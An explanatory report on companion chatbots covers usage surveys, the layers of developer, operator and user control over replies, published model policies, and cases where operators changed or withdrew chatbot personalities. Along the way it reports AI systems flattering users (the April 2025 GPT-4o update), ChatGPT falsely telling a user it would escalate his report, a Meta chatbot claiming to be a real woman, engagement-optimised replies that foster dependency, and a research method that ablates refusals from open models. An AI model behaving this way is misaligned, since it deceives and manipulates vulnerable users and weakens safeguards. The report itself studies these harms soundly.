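# Who controls how companion chatbots respond, and should that power be regulated?

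## What is a companion chatbot, and who uses one?

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI system that a company designs, or a person uses, for a continuing social or emotional relationship. The user writes or speaks to it, and it replies as a friend, partner or patient listener would, keeping some of the history from one conversation to the next. Replika, which the American company Luka released in 2017, is one of the oldest apps sold for this purpose. More people look for something similar in ChatGPT, which OpenAI built for general tasks. The company that provides a chatbot to users is its operator. Whether or not it built the underlying software, the operator decides how the chatbot answers a user who declares love, describes a bad night or tries to say goodbye.

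### Dedicated products and general-purpose chatbots

*Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) describes companion chatbots as conversational agents for sustained social interaction, typically with a consistent persona. The clearest examples are dedicated products such as Replika, Character.AI, Chai, Nomi and Talkie. Replika and Nomi users shape their own companion, while people on Character.AI, Chai and Talkie mostly pick from huge catalogues of characters, many of them written by other users. These products typically express affection and recall personal details. Many add an avatar or a voice, some offer romantic or sexual role-play, and some send messages unprompted.

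General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, can also serve as companions, with no special app. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) studied the Reddit forum r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, where more than 75,000 members discuss romantic AI companions, most of them on ChatGPT. Members give the chatbot a particular character, for instance by writing instructions about how it should behave, and then work to preserve that character when the operator changes the software.

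A definition therefore has to cover how people use a chatbot as well as how it is designed, so its boundary is imprecise. Asking ChatGPT once how to apologise to a sister does not make it a companion, but telling it about every week of a divorce perhaps does, even if the user never set out to find one. Fraser and colleagues note that many users begin with practical tasks and only later embrace the relationship. Legislators and pollsters have both had to draw a line, and pollsters have drawn it in such different places that their results look contradictory unless one compares the questions they asked.

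### How many people use them

The Pew Research Center asked the most specific recent questions, in a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of adults use chatbots and 44% use ChatGPT. A chart from the same survey shows that 10% of adults say they ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Among adults under 30, the shares are 20% and 7% (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

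*The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026) gives a much larger number. It reports a May 2026 Elon University poll that classed 27% of adult internet users as "AI companion users". The poll counted anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement and advice on personal matters. Two thirds of this group had used one for entertainment, but only 20% had used one for companionship when lonely, and 9% for romantic chat. That 20% is about 5% of adult internet users, close to Pew's 4%. Both polls therefore put the share of American adults who use a chatbot for company at roughly one in twenty, or over ten million people.

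In the Elon poll's broad group, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI. Rules that covered only dedicated companion apps such as Character.AI would miss most of the activity.

Surveys of teenagers have the same problem of definition. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, conducted in the autumn of 2025. It found that 64% used chatbots, 16% had used them for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families about media, published a better-known figure in *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025). It asked 1,060 teenagers about "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", a definition that included ChatGPT and Claude as well as purpose-built apps, according to Axios'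 *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025). The figure also includes teenagers who had tried one only once.

Newer figures show that AI use starts young, but they don't measure companionship. In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reported that 77% of teenagers and 36% of nine-year-olds had ever used AI in their free time. Only 11% of the teenage users said they enjoyed it "a lot", which is at least as consistent with using AI for homework as with treating it as a friend.

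All these figures count people, and counting messages gives a different impression. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Aaron Chatterji and colleagues used an automated classifier to sort a large sample of ChatGPT messages by topic. They placed only 1.9% under relationships and personal reflection. The paper reports 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, so that share would be about 340 million messages a week.

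There is less evidence from outside the United States. *Stealing Hearts, and Data* (Browning, 2026) collects worldwide totals from press and trade sources: more than 40 million users for Replika, more than 25 million for Character.AI and more than 660 million for Xiaoice, a social chatbot that Microsoft launched in 2014. Such totals do not separate people who talk to a companion every night from people who opened the app once, so they are poor evidence of how common attachment is.

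### How the software produces a reply

Nearly all these products use a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large amount of human writing. Given some text, the model estimates which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the reply is complete. *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* (Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys, 2027) contrasts chatbots with social robots, which seem human largely because engineers gave them faces or gestures. A chatbot seems human because it produces language, so some of the effect arises even when nobody planned it, and developers may not be able to remove it fully.

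Developers can steer how a language model replies. The first tool is fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further to change how it behaves, often towards replies that people rate highly. Without fine-tuning, a model given the message "I feel awful tonight" might continue it like a page of a novel. After fine-tuning, it answers as a listener would, and the examples and ratings used in that training influence whether its replies are brisk, gushing or reserved.

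The second tool is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator places before every conversation. Users usually can't see it. It might give the chatbot a name, an age and a teasing sense of humour, or list subjects to avoid. The operator can change it in minutes without retraining the model.

A companion chatbot's memory comes from the operator's software, which saves facts or summaries from earlier chats and inserts some of them into the text that the model processes before it replies. The model itself normally keeps nothing between conversations. When a companion asks how Tuesday's job interview went, the software has fetched a note about the interview. The operator decides what to save and when to bring it up, so memory is one of several ways to control what a companion says.

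### Why people respond to a machine they know is a machine

People were drawn to chatbots long before language models existed. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published a description of ELIZA, a program that searched a typed sentence for keywords and used fixed rules to turn the sentence into a reply. Its most famous script imitated a psychotherapist, so if someone mentioned their mother, it might respond with a request to hear more about their family. ELIZA had no model of the world and did not understand the person typing. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it so she could continue in private. The tendency to attribute understanding to such a program became known as the ELIZA effect.

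In the 1990s Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford tested people's tendency to treat computers socially, under the slogan "computers are social actors". In one study a computer tutored people, who then rated its teaching on either the same machine or a different one. Those who used the same machine gave kinder ratings, much as people soften criticism when they give it face to face. The participants were experienced computer users, and they denied that they would ever be polite to a machine. In 2000 Youngme Moon found something closer to companionship. People revealed more about themselves to a computer that first displayed a remark about itself, such as how rarely anyone used its full processing speed.

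Researchers have two compatible explanations for why people respond socially to chatbots. The first, which Fraser and colleagues call the Media Equation, is that language, interaction and a recognisable social role are enough to trigger social responses automatically, even when people don't believe a person is there. The second, Media Evocation, adds that the same cues can make people stop and reflect on what the machine is. Companion chatbots provide these cues continuously, so users have repeated occasions for both reactions.

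Fraser and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that users typically know the system is artificial but still find the exchange meaningful, so "deluded" is the wrong word for most of them. One respondent to the Elon poll said that AI doesn't care, but it "is good at making me feel like it does". But 36% in the same poll agreed that AI "cares about my well-being", and some people are deceived. Browning recounts the death of a 76-year-old New Jersey man, cognitively impaired since a stroke, who fell while hurrying to meet a Meta chatbot that had repeatedly assured him it was a real woman.

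Most companion chatbot users appear to have close relationships, although the stereotype of the friendless user is partly true. In the full tables of the Elon poll, *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) reports that only 3% of its companion users have no close relationships, while 76% have three or more, and 77% are satisfied with the number of close friends they have. Some people with partners also use chatbots. Utah Policy's *Secret Soulmates* describes a survey of 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 in which 15% of those dating, engaged or married regularly used AI romantic companions. That share is about double what Pew found for companionship of any kind among people under 30, so the exact figure may be unreliable.

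Yet 56% of the Elon group also said they often go several days without much social interaction, and those with fewer ties rely on the chatbot more. Among users with two or fewer close relationships, 44% consider AI a friend, compared with 23% of those with six or more. The pattern looks stronger on a dedicated app. In a Stanford study that Browning cites, 90% of 1,006 student users of Replika reported loneliness, compared with 53% of American college students generally. Not everyone who uses a companion chatbot is lonely, but loneliness is common among those who use one most seriously. Surveys taken at a single moment cannot show whether the chatbot eases that loneliness or prolongs it.

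### How operators earn money

Most companion apps let people talk for free and sell a subscription that adds features such as voice calls or better memory. Replika has at times reserved romantic role-play for paying subscribers. Some operators also show advertisements. General-purpose chatbots rely heavily on subscriptions too, though companionship is a small part of what their subscribers pay for.

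Conversations are also valuable as data. Browning argues that developers need fresh dialogue to make their companions more engaging and lifelike, and so add features that prolong chats, such as probing questions. Operators may also share what users disclose with advertisers or other third parties. Teo and colleagues propose the term "intimacy capitalism" for business that monetises and shapes close relationships in this way.

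The incentive is real, but more talk does not always bring more profit. The operator pays for the computing power behind every reply, so a subscriber who pays a flat fee and talks all night may be unprofitable. Under a subscription, the operator makes money when users keep renewing. It can get them to renew by offering useful or pleasant company or by making them feel unable to leave, and both bring in the same revenue.

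### Why the operator's choices matter

Someone has to decide how a companion chatbot responds when a user expresses sadness or affection. If a user writes "I love you", the chatbot may say it back, deflect, or remind the user that it is software, and none of these replies is neutral. The operator's response policy is the set of choices that determines such replies, whether written as instructions or trained into the model.

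A chatbot's response policy applies to everyone who uses the product, and a revision can reach them all within days. Fraser and colleagues cite OpenAI figures indicating that 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million users, or more than a million people, have conversations each week that involve suicidal thoughts or intentions. The replies are harder for the public to read and object to than a newspaper's advice column, because they appear on one person's screen at a time and are worded differently for each. Outsiders see them only when a user posts them, a court obtains them or a researcher poses as a user.

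Fraser and colleagues describe the result as growing control of intimacy at scale, which makes it possible to control people through intimacy. Users have some power of their own because they can write their own instructions or switch to a competitor, though switching may be painful for someone attached to a particular companion. The question is whether that power is enough, or whether the law should limit how one company may respond to the private feelings of millions of people.

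## Who decides what a companion chatbot says?

Suppose a user tells a companion chatbot, "I had an awful day and you are the only one I can talk to." The chatbot could invite the user to say more, declare its love or suggest ringing a friend. The company that trained the language model, the operator and whoever wrote the chatbot's character all made choices that shape the reply, most of them before the user opened the app. The user has some say too.

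One company may fill several of these roles. OpenAI both trains the models behind ChatGPT and runs the service, whereas a small companion app may pay to use a model from a supplier such as OpenAI and add little more than a character and a payment page. The table lists the layers of control roughly in the order they take effect.

| Layer | Who controls it | Who can usually see it | What ranks above it |
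|---|---|---|---|
| Training and behaviour rules | Model developer | The developer; the public can read any published rules | Later fine-tuning can change it |
| Fine-tuning for the product | Operator | Operator | The developer's contract terms |
| System prompt | Operator | Operator | The developer's hard rules |
| Persona description | The user or the character's creator | Its author, and others if the author shares it | The system prompt |
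| Memory | The operator's software, which draws on the user's words | The operator; the user sees part of it | The operator's choice of what to save and use |
| Filters and routing | Operator, sometimes the supplier | Operator | Nothing in the conversation |
| Personal settings | User | User and operator | Everything above |

### How each layer changes the reply

The developer's training determines which replies the model is likely to produce. Some developers publish a description of the behaviour they are aiming for, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which neither outside businesses nor users can override, from defaults, which they can. A general-purpose model with no other instructions would probably answer the awful-day message kindly and without romance, because that is the default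 its developer trained. But training is imprecise. Joanne Jang of OpenAI, in *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, describes model behaviour as a mixture of explicit design decisions and the way those decisions generalise, which is partly unintended. For example, a developer that rewards a model for sounding patient with confused customers may also get a model that sounds devoted to a user in a late-night conversation.

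An operator can then fine-tune the model for its own product. This requires some measure of which replies are good, which may be people's ratings, the length of a session or whether the user comes back the next day. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine and colleagues, 2023) gives an unusually frank account of how researchers at Chai approached this. They trained a second model on records of how people had behaved in past chats, and it scored replies by how engaging they were likely to be. The chatbot then drafted several replies to each message, and the software discarded those with low scores. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%.

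Chai's chatbot could learn to make people dependent without anyone at the company deciding that it should. If "you're the only one I want to talk to as well" keeps users typing for longer than "have you told your sister?", a system of this kind will learn to favor the first reply. Training on user ratings carries a milder version of the same risk, because people like to hear that they are right. When OpenAI withdrew a fawning ChatGPT update in April 2025, it partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Flattering users or agreeing with them regardless of the merits is called sycophancy.

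An operator might write in the system prompt that the companion is called Mia, adores the user and never brings up therapists. The awful-day message would then probably get an affectionate answer with no mention of outside help. The user could ask Mia to behave differently, but the operator's instructions normally take precedence. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), under the current Spec OpenAI sets the boundaries, outside developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within the limits set by both.

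In its October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) instructed its models to keep system prompts private by default and to avoid confirming or denying that confidential instructions exist. One example concerns a bot called Fred, whose operator doesn't want users to know that it runs on GPT-4. If a user asks, the approved answer is that Fred isn't sure. OpenAI added that a model should not quietly follow instructions in a way that misleads the user, but it made an exception for instructions explicitly marked confidential, which leaves operators plenty of room to mislead users. OpenAI can also insert its own messages into conversations on other companies' apps, and those companies may not know.

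A persona description works much like a system prompt, except that a private individual often writes it. On Character.AI the author is usually another user, who can hide the full description from the people who chat with the character. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) compares chatbots with novels and video games. A novelist fixes the whole story, and a game studio fixes the space in which players act. A chatbot company has less control than either, because it chooses only an initial personality and some limits, and users supply much of the rest.

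Their example is a woman called Ayrin, who set up ChatGPT as a dominant, possessive boyfriend named Leo. As they chatted, the model gave Leo two other lovers, building on a fantasy she had shared. If Leo answered the awful-day message possessively, that would be partly Ayrin's doing, but OpenAI would still have decided to let ChatGPT play a possessive boyfriend.

The model's replies depend partly on which saved notes the software retrieves. With a note that the user's sister visits on Sundays, the model can mention her. If the software retrieves only a pet name and last week's quarrel at work, the reply will probably be more intimate and less useful. In a very long ChatGPT conversation, the software also drops the oldest material, and the user may not realise.

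*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a second kind of memory that OpenAI keeps, called "safety summaries". These are short notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of risk. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern, such as suicide. So if the user had hinted at suicide on Monday, the awful-day message on Wednesday might get a more cautious answer, and the reason would not appear in Wednesday's conversation. In OpenAI's tests the notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which is good, though a mistake in a note about suicide still matters.

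Filters and routers operate outside the model. A filter is a program that checks the user's message, the draft reply or both, and can block the reply or add a crisis line to it. A router selects which model will answer. Personas and custom instructions can't override either one, because neither follows instructions from the conversation. A message such as "You are the only one I can talk to" might trigger both.

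Users have the remaining control. They can pick a tone, write standing instructions, delete memories or ask for another reply. On a linked teenage account, a parent can control some of these settings, for example by switching memory off. Some participants in a study by Lee and colleagues moved their companion to a rival platform by transferring its description. Participants also found changes by technology companies more disruptive than anything their friends, online communities or the general public did. The interviews and survey covered only a few dozen committed users, but their complaint is consistent with how control is divided, since a setting works only as long as the operator supports it. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would offer mature content to adults who verified their age, and abandoned the plan in March 2026.

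### What OpenAI tells its models to do

OpenAI has published more than its rivals about conversations like this one. Its October 2025 Spec included a rule called "Respect real-world ties" at the highest level of authority, so neither operators nor users could switch it off. The rule bars the model from any relationship that undermines a person's capacity or desire for human ones, and from escalating emotional closeness on its own initiative.

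In one of OpenAI's worked examples, which is close to the awful-day message, a user mentions feeling a little lonely tonight. OpenAI approves a reply that expresses sympathy, offers to talk and asks what would help. It rejects one in which the chatbot wishes it could hold the user and adds, "You are so special to me." Mia's operator could not get the adoring version from an OpenAI model that followed this guidance, regardless of the system prompt.

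On 29 October 2026, OpenAI replaced that text with a version organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). It removed much of the detailed style guidance and added advice on how memories and other context should inform a reply. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. The 2025 examples are therefore probably still a fair guide to what OpenAI wants, even where the wording has changed.

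OpenAI has also trained its models to respond to emotional reliance. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) identifies an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships, wellbeing or obligations as a sign of concern. OpenAI wrote a guide to good and bad replies, asked clinicians to write model answers and rate outputs, and retrained the system. In its sample conversation, a user says they prefer talking to AI over real people. The chatbot thanks the user, explains that it is there to add to what people give and "not replace them", and asks what makes these conversations feel easier.

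OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened attachment. It reported that replies that broke its policy on emotional reliance fell by about 80% after the retraining. Clinicians who compared answers to difficult conversations found 42% fewer undesirable ones from the retrained model than from the older GPT-4o.

These numbers are good evidence that an operator can quickly change how a chatbot responds to attachment for all users. They are weaker evidence that users are better off, because OpenAI wrote the policy, built most of the tests and then measured how well its model complied. The clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time across the mental health topics, so one psychiatrist may consider a reply properly caring while another considers it too warm or too cold.

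### Sending distressed users to a different model

Besides training its models, OpenAI can control responses by choosing which model answers. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025), OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would begin to send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the person had selected. Reasoning models spend longer working through a problem before answering. OpenAI argued that they follow safety guidelines more consistently and that it is harder for users to get them to break those guidelines.

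ChatGPT soon turned out to switch models for more than acute distress. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said it did so for "sensitive or emotional topics", according to The Decoder. Each switch applied to a single message, and users learned of it only if they asked. heise online's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* adds that the substitute could be a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had developed to respond with particular care. The Decoder also describes one user's technical tests, which suggested that harmless personal remarks and questions about the chatbot's persona often triggered the switch.

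There is a reasonable case for switching a user in crisis to another model without notice. They should get the most reliable model available, and announcing the change might feel like a rebuff. But a person who has spent months with one model may get an answer from another just as they write that the first is the only one they can talk to. Critics called the practice patronising, and the lack of notice is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's stated commitment to openness about its rules. The issue later became moot for devoted users of GPT-4o, because OpenAI withdrew that model from ChatGPT.

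Users also cannot rely on a chatbot to tell them what is going on. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks. For nearly a month, ChatGPT had encouraged Brooks to believe that he had to save the world. When he realised what had happened and wanted to report it, ChatGPT falsely told him that it would escalate the conversation for review inside OpenAI. Adler also found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in those transcripts, so the company had the means to spot the problem. Human review is also inadequate. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read.

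The gap between policy and behaviour is clearest for teenagers. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) promised extra care with romantic role-play and more encouragement to seek support offline. It also described software that estimates a user's age and applies the teenage rules when the age is uncertain. Ten months later, Common Sense Media tested "ChatGPT for Teens" and found that the promised guardrails were not working as described, according to *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

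OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully match the Spec, because training lags behind the text and can't cover every situation. Its March 2026 account also repeats a commitment to optimise replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". That is the right commitment, but outsiders can't check it because the signals used in training are not public. Fraser and colleagues similarly conclude that OpenAI's self-regulation as a whole leads the world in addressing unhealthy relationships with chatbots but provides little accountability or transparency.

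### Anthropic, Meta and xAI

In its current constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic relies less on specific rules than OpenAI does and more on the model's judgement. The company wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return because it does them good and not because they feel compelled. Its test for acceptable reliance is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude may give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

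Claude should therefore respond to the awful-day message by listening first, and mention other people without pushing the user towards them. Users can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help if there are no signs of danger. Businesses that build on Claude can give it a different name and personality and restrict what it discusses, but Anthropic does not allow them to turn it against its users' interests. For example, they may not have it manipulate users or deny that it is an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

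Meta's rules became public in August 2025, when Reuters reported on an internal document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. It allowed a chatbot to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversations, but not to describe children under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document. The standards also did not forbid a chatbot to tell users that it was a real person, as a Meta chatbot had repeatedly told the New Jersey man who died on his way to meet it.

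Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It called the passages about children erroneous, though several departments had approved them, and removed them only after Reuters asked about them. Later that month it said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers, and in January 2026 it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version was ready. The policy Reuters described is no longer in force, but it remains the best evidence of what an operator may permit when it expects nobody outside to read the rules.

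xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took yet another approach with Ani, an animated companion that it added to its Grok app in July 2025. Ani's system prompt became public that summer. In it xAI instructed the model to play a girlfriend who is crazily in love with the user, in a codependent relationship, extremely jealous and expecting undivided adoration. A character who followed those instructions would be delighted to hear that she was the only one the user could talk to. xAI can rewrite the prompt whenever it likes, so the 2025 text shows what the company chose at launch and not necessarily how Ani behaves today.

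OpenAI's rejected example and xAI's instructions describe nearly the same behaviour. OpenAI treats it as a violation and lets no customer enable it, while xAI wrote it into the product. Both companies had language models that could produce either reply, so the difference comes from policy rather than technology.

### Pressure from app stores, payment firms and suppliers

Operators answer to other companies as well as to their users. Most people reach a companion app through Apple's or Google's store, and either firm can reject an app or insist on changes. Both prohibit pornographic apps. Google also requires apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive output from inside the app. Enforcement is patchy. When Ani appeared in Grok, Apple's store listed the app as suitable for users aged 12 and over, as the newsletter Platformer noted at the time. Apple bases these ratings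 largely on developers' answers to a questionnaire.

Payment firms have a cruder form of control over what companion chatbots say, because operators need to take cards to sell subscriptions. Stripe, which serves many small internet businesses, refuses to process payments for content designed for sexual gratification. In May 2025 Civitai, a site where people share image-generating models, lost its card processor over sexual material even though it had already tightened its rules to satisfy payment companies. Civitai does not sell companions, but apps that offer erotic role-play depend on the same processors.

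A model supplier can go further and cut off a chatbot. In 2021 OpenAI ended access for Project December, the programmer Jason Rohrer's service for creating custom chatbots. One man had used it to simulate his dead fiancée. Rohrer had refused to add the filters and monitoring OpenAI wanted. In November 2025 OpenAI suspended the toymaker FoloToy after the consumer group PIRG found that a talking teddy bear running on an OpenAI model would discuss sexual fetishes. The bear was back on sale within weeks.

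This is private regulation, and it can work faster than any legislature. But app stores and card companies have focused their rules on sex, illegal content and risks to their own reputations. They have little reason to act against an app that answers a user's message about an awful day with "you don't need anyone but me." An operator can also escape their pressure by selling through a website instead of an app store, or by moving to a less demanding supplier.

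### Companions that run at home

Some users avoid operators by running a model on their own computers. Several developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The weights are the numbers that a model learned in training. A small model with 8 billion weights, compressed to half a byte each, takes up about 4 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary gaming computer. Free programs such as SillyTavern add characters and memory. The user then writes the system prompt, can read everything that goes into the model, and decides whether to have a filter. No company can withdraw the companion or change its personality.

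The developer's training is the only layer of control that comes with a downloaded model, and users can change even that. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) studied 13 open chat models and found that refusals depended on one consistent pattern in each model's internal activity. When the researchers erased that pattern, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests but kept nearly all their other abilities. Hobbyists now share many models modified this way. Developers attach licence terms to their weights, but they can't see what happens on a private computer.

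This freedom means that if the awful day was worse than the message suggests, there may be no crisis line, no safety summary and no second model to take over unless the user installed them. Most people lack the skill or patience to set up such a system, and the largest open-weight models need far more memory than a home computer has. Users who want one of those generally rent it from a hosting company, which can impose its own terms. A law that places duties on operators would reach that company only if it defined "operator" broadly enough, and it would not reach a person who runs a companion at home for their own use.

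## What happens when an operator changes a chatbot's personality?

When a companion chatbot runs on a company's servers, the company can change its behavior overnight. Four cases since 2023 show the extent of this power: Replika's removal of erotic role-play, a ChatGPT update that led it to flatter users, the withdrawal of OpenAI's GPT-4o model and Character.AI's decision to end open-ended conversation for teenagers. In each case the company decided without consulting users, and in three it later reversed at least part of the change.

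### Replika drops erotic role-play

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the maker of Replika, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that the app let minors see sexual content. It gave Luka 20 days to comply. As De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) recount in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, Luka strengthened its age checks and also removed erotic role-play for all users worldwide, including adults who had paid for it. A companion that used to flirt back now replied, "let's change the subject." Roughly half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion, and some had bought lifetime subscriptions for $300.

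The regulator's order concerned Italian data and the protection of children. Luka chose the much wider change and did not warn users, who didn't know why it had happened or how long it would last. Some described heartbreak and sudden rejection, and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March Luka gave users the option to return to their original companion, but only if they had joined before 1 February.

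### Why a new personality can feel like a death

The underlying problem, which De Freitas and colleagues call "identity discontinuity", is that users no longer see the companion as the same individual, even if its name and face stay the same. The idea comes from research on how people judge whether someone, such as a relative with dementia, is still the same person. People tend to find a change in someone's morality or personality more disruptive than a loss of memories.

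The team ran five studies. In the first, 101 Replika users recruited on Reddit rated their companion above a close friend for closeness, support and satisfaction. Only a close family member scored higher. In the second, 120 users imagined permanently losing Replika and various other things. On a 100-point scale, expected mourning averaged 64 for Replika, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. Users expected to mourn Replika more than a favourite app or car, but to be about equally disappointed by losing any of the three.

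For the third study, researchers analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the change to 141 a day after it, while positive ones rose from 24 to 60. They found no similar shift in early 2022 or around another Replika update. The total number of posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, and the number that mentioned refunds rose from 3 to 321. Those 63 posts were only 0.65% of the posts written after the change, and unhappy users had more reason to post. The study is good evidence that the change hurt some people, but it can't be used to estimate what share of Replika's users were hurt.

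Forum posts also can't show what caused the distress, so the fourth study was an experiment with 320 users of various companion apps. Participants imagined an update that either changed nothing or made their companion cold and uninterested in them. Half of each group also read that they could return to the original. The table shows how much participants expected to mourn, on average, out of 100.

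| Imagined update | No way back | Option to return |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8 | 16 |
| Companion turns cold | 51 | 39 |

The option to return reduced mourning, but mourning was still far higher than if the company had changed nothing. The option also slightly raised mourning among people whose companion had stayed the same, perhaps because it made them suspect a hidden change.

The fifth study found that even an improvement can hurt users. Among 302 users, better language skills raised expected mourning from 14 to 21, and an upgrade that let the companion love more than 600 other users at the same time raised it to 40. People don't always predict their own grief well, so the order of the scores matters more than their exact values. Both the experiments and the Replika posts suggest that users object most to changes that damage the relationship, regardless of what the engineers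 think of those changes.

### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. The company expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day. The rollback took about a day.

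The problem came from training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, software scores them using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. One signal may measure whether an answer is correct, another whether users like it, and the weight given to each shapes the model's character. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changed how memory was used, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

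Before OpenAI released the update, a few expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The automated tests looked good, but none of them specifically tracked sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update liked it, and OpenAI sided with them over the expert testers, which it later called the wrong decision. It promised to announce even subtle changes and to treat personality problems as a reason to block a launch.

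This case is a problem for anyone who thinks operators should give users what they prefer, because users in the trial preferred the version that flattered them. It is also the least painful of the four reversals and removals, because the update had been out for only a few days and few people can have become attached to it.

### GPT-4o leaves, returns and leaves again

The older GPT-4o, by contrast, had been ChatGPT's default model since May 2024. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. There was no transition period, and people's existing GPT-4o chats opened in GPT-5 (Willison, 2025). *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration.

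The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users had it again by default, but free users did not. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that Altman admitted it had been a mistake to suddenly remove models people depended on. He also pledged "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. For those who disliked GPT-5, he promised a warmer update that would be "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o", as quoted in BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models*.

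On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) gave users 15 days' notice that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It argued that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models now offered the warmth and customisation people had asked for. That percentage understates demand, because only paying users could choose GPT-4o and they had to select it in a submenu for every new chat. Even so, it could mean hundreds of thousands of people, according to *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima. The article also reports that officials said in internal meetings that the company had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain, a reason OpenAI left out of its announcement.

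More than 21,000 people signed a petition to save GPT-4o, and one woman told the BBC that she was in tears over the "death" of her AI husband, Barry, as Small (2026) reports in *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model*. This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. It had presented GPT-5.1 partly as a response to feedback from GPT-4o users, but it removed that model from ChatGPT on 11 March, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Users who had moved their companions to GPT-5.1 had to move them again within a month.

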